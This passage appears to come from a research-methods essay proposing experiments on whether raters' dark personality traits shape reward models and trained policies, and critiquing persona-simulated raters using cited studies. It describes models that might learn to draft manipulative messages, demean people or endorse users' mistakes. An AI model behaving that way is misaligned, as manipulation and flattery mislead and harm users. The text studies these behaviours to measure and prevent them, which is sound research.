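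The test also assumes that the measurements work. A bad questionnaire and careless labels push correlations towards zero, which makes it easier to find equivalence where there is none. The experiment should therefore include a manipulation that is expected to produce a difference, such as the written rule. If the rule does not reduce dark choices for anyone, the raters probably weren't reading, and the absence of a trait effect is not evidence of equivalence.

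### A proposed training experiment

The labelling experiment tests only the link between traits and labels. To find out whether a difference in labels carries over to trained models, researchers could take the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of a large pool of raters on a trait and have both groups label the same pairs under the same instruction. They would then train one model on each group's labels, using the same number of labels and the same settings. Ali and colleagues compared demographic groups in a similar way and found small differences between models, but they did not include random groups of raters for comparison.

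Researchers need to remove careless raters before forming the groups. If 5% of the pool clicks at random and the researchers select for high psychopathy scores, nearly a fifth of the "high-scoring" group will be random clickers. A model trained on that group's feedback would learn from noisier labels, and it might behave worse even if no rater preferred bad behaviour.

Any two groups of people will produce slightly different models, so the researchers need to know how large a gap arises by chance. They can split the selected raters at random into two halves, train a model on each half and measure the gap, doing this for 19 different random splits. If trait scores make no difference, the gap between the high- and low-scoring groups has a 1 in 20 chance of being larger than all 19 random gaps.

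Training results also vary between runs on the same labels, because of random factors such as the order of the examples. Suppose a model's rate of manipulation has a standard deviation of two percentage points between runs. The gap between two single models would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, even with identical labels. Averaging five runs for each set of labels reduces this to 1.3 points. With 20 splits, two sets of labels per split and five runs per set, the experiment takes 200 training runs, which is realistic for small models but probably not for the largest ones.

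The researchers could save some of this work by training only reward models at first. If the two groups' reward models score unseen pairs alike, the difference between the groups has been lost before it could reach a policy. If the scores differ, it makes sense to train policies and check whether their outputs differ too.

Repeating the comparison with raters following their own preferences and then the written rule would show whether the rule reduces the effect of raters' traits on the model as well as on the labels. The researchers should also train models on mixtures in which high scorers supply 3%, 10% or 30% of the labels, because a real difference between two extreme groups might vanish at the shares found in a normal pool.

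The main test should be how the models behave on new prompts. The researchers could count how often each model drafts a manipulative message, such as the one to the business partner, demeans someone or endorses a user's mistake. Raters should judge the answers against a written rule, without knowing which model wrote each one. If one model manipulates in 20% of its answers, detecting a rate of 23.5% in another takes about 2,200 answers per model, spread over many different prompts. Giving the models the SD3 as well takes little extra effort, but a difference that appears only in the questionnaire would be weak evidence.

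Researchers should also test the models' general ability. If the model trained on high scorers' labels is also worse at arithmetic, noisy labels may have damaged it in general, and it would be harder to attribute a higher rate of manipulation to the raters' preferences.

### Simulated raters as a pilot

Recruiting hundreds of raters is expensive, so a researcher might first prompt a language model to choose between answers as a person high in psychopathy would. Studies of simulated demographic groups suggest that the results could be misleading.

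In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared each model's ratings with those of real annotators, with and without a profile telling the model to judge as, for example, a Black person or a woman. The table shows results on a scale from 0 to 1 for models trained to follow instructions.

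| Group and rating | Real group's difference from the average annotator | Change in the models' ratings caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

With the profile, the models' ratings overstated a real difference for Black annotators, showed a nonexistent one for women and reversed one for Asian annotators. The profile moved the models' offensiveness ratings further from those of all three groups. Larger models were no better at using profiles. Base models, which have not had instruction training, became slightly more accurate for every group when given a profile, so the problem seems to come from some training after the base stage.

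That study did not simulate personality, but the risk may be greater when a model does. Real people high in dark traits usually still prefer good conduct, whereas a model told to be a psychopath might choose the cruel answer every time because the word suggests cruelty. The pilot would then greatly overestimate the trait effect, and a researcher who relied on it would recruit far too few people.

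Safety training could also cause the opposite error. If a model refuses the darkest personas most often, the remaining simulated raters will be milder than the real ones. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave 162 personas to seven since-replaced models, including GPT-4. The personas answered the attitude scales that Sap and colleagues had used with crowd workers, then rated the same kinds of posts. In six of the seven models, the correlations between attitudes and ratings resembled the human ones more than chance would explain. However, the personas rarely scored above about 3 out of 5 for racist beliefs. GPT-4 also refused to answer as some political figures in 98% of cases and as others in only 23%.

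A persona based on a person's own choices might work better than one based on a label. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier findings that demographic labels predict a rater's judgements less well than the rater's past annotations or values do. Researchers could show a model 20 annotations from a real rater who scores high on a trait and have it predict that person's next 20. Because this requires real raters, it can extend a small human pilot but not replace one.

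Simulated raters are still useful for checking the materials. They can reveal that one answer in a pair is obviously better written, that a rule can be read two ways or that the analysis code fails when raters skip a pair. But an AI judge is not neutral even without a persona, since the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested agreed best with White and college-educated annotators. A pilot with 50 to 100 people would better show which pairs are close. It could not measure a correlation of 0.10, but it could estimate the reliability of the labels, which is needed to calculate the sample size.
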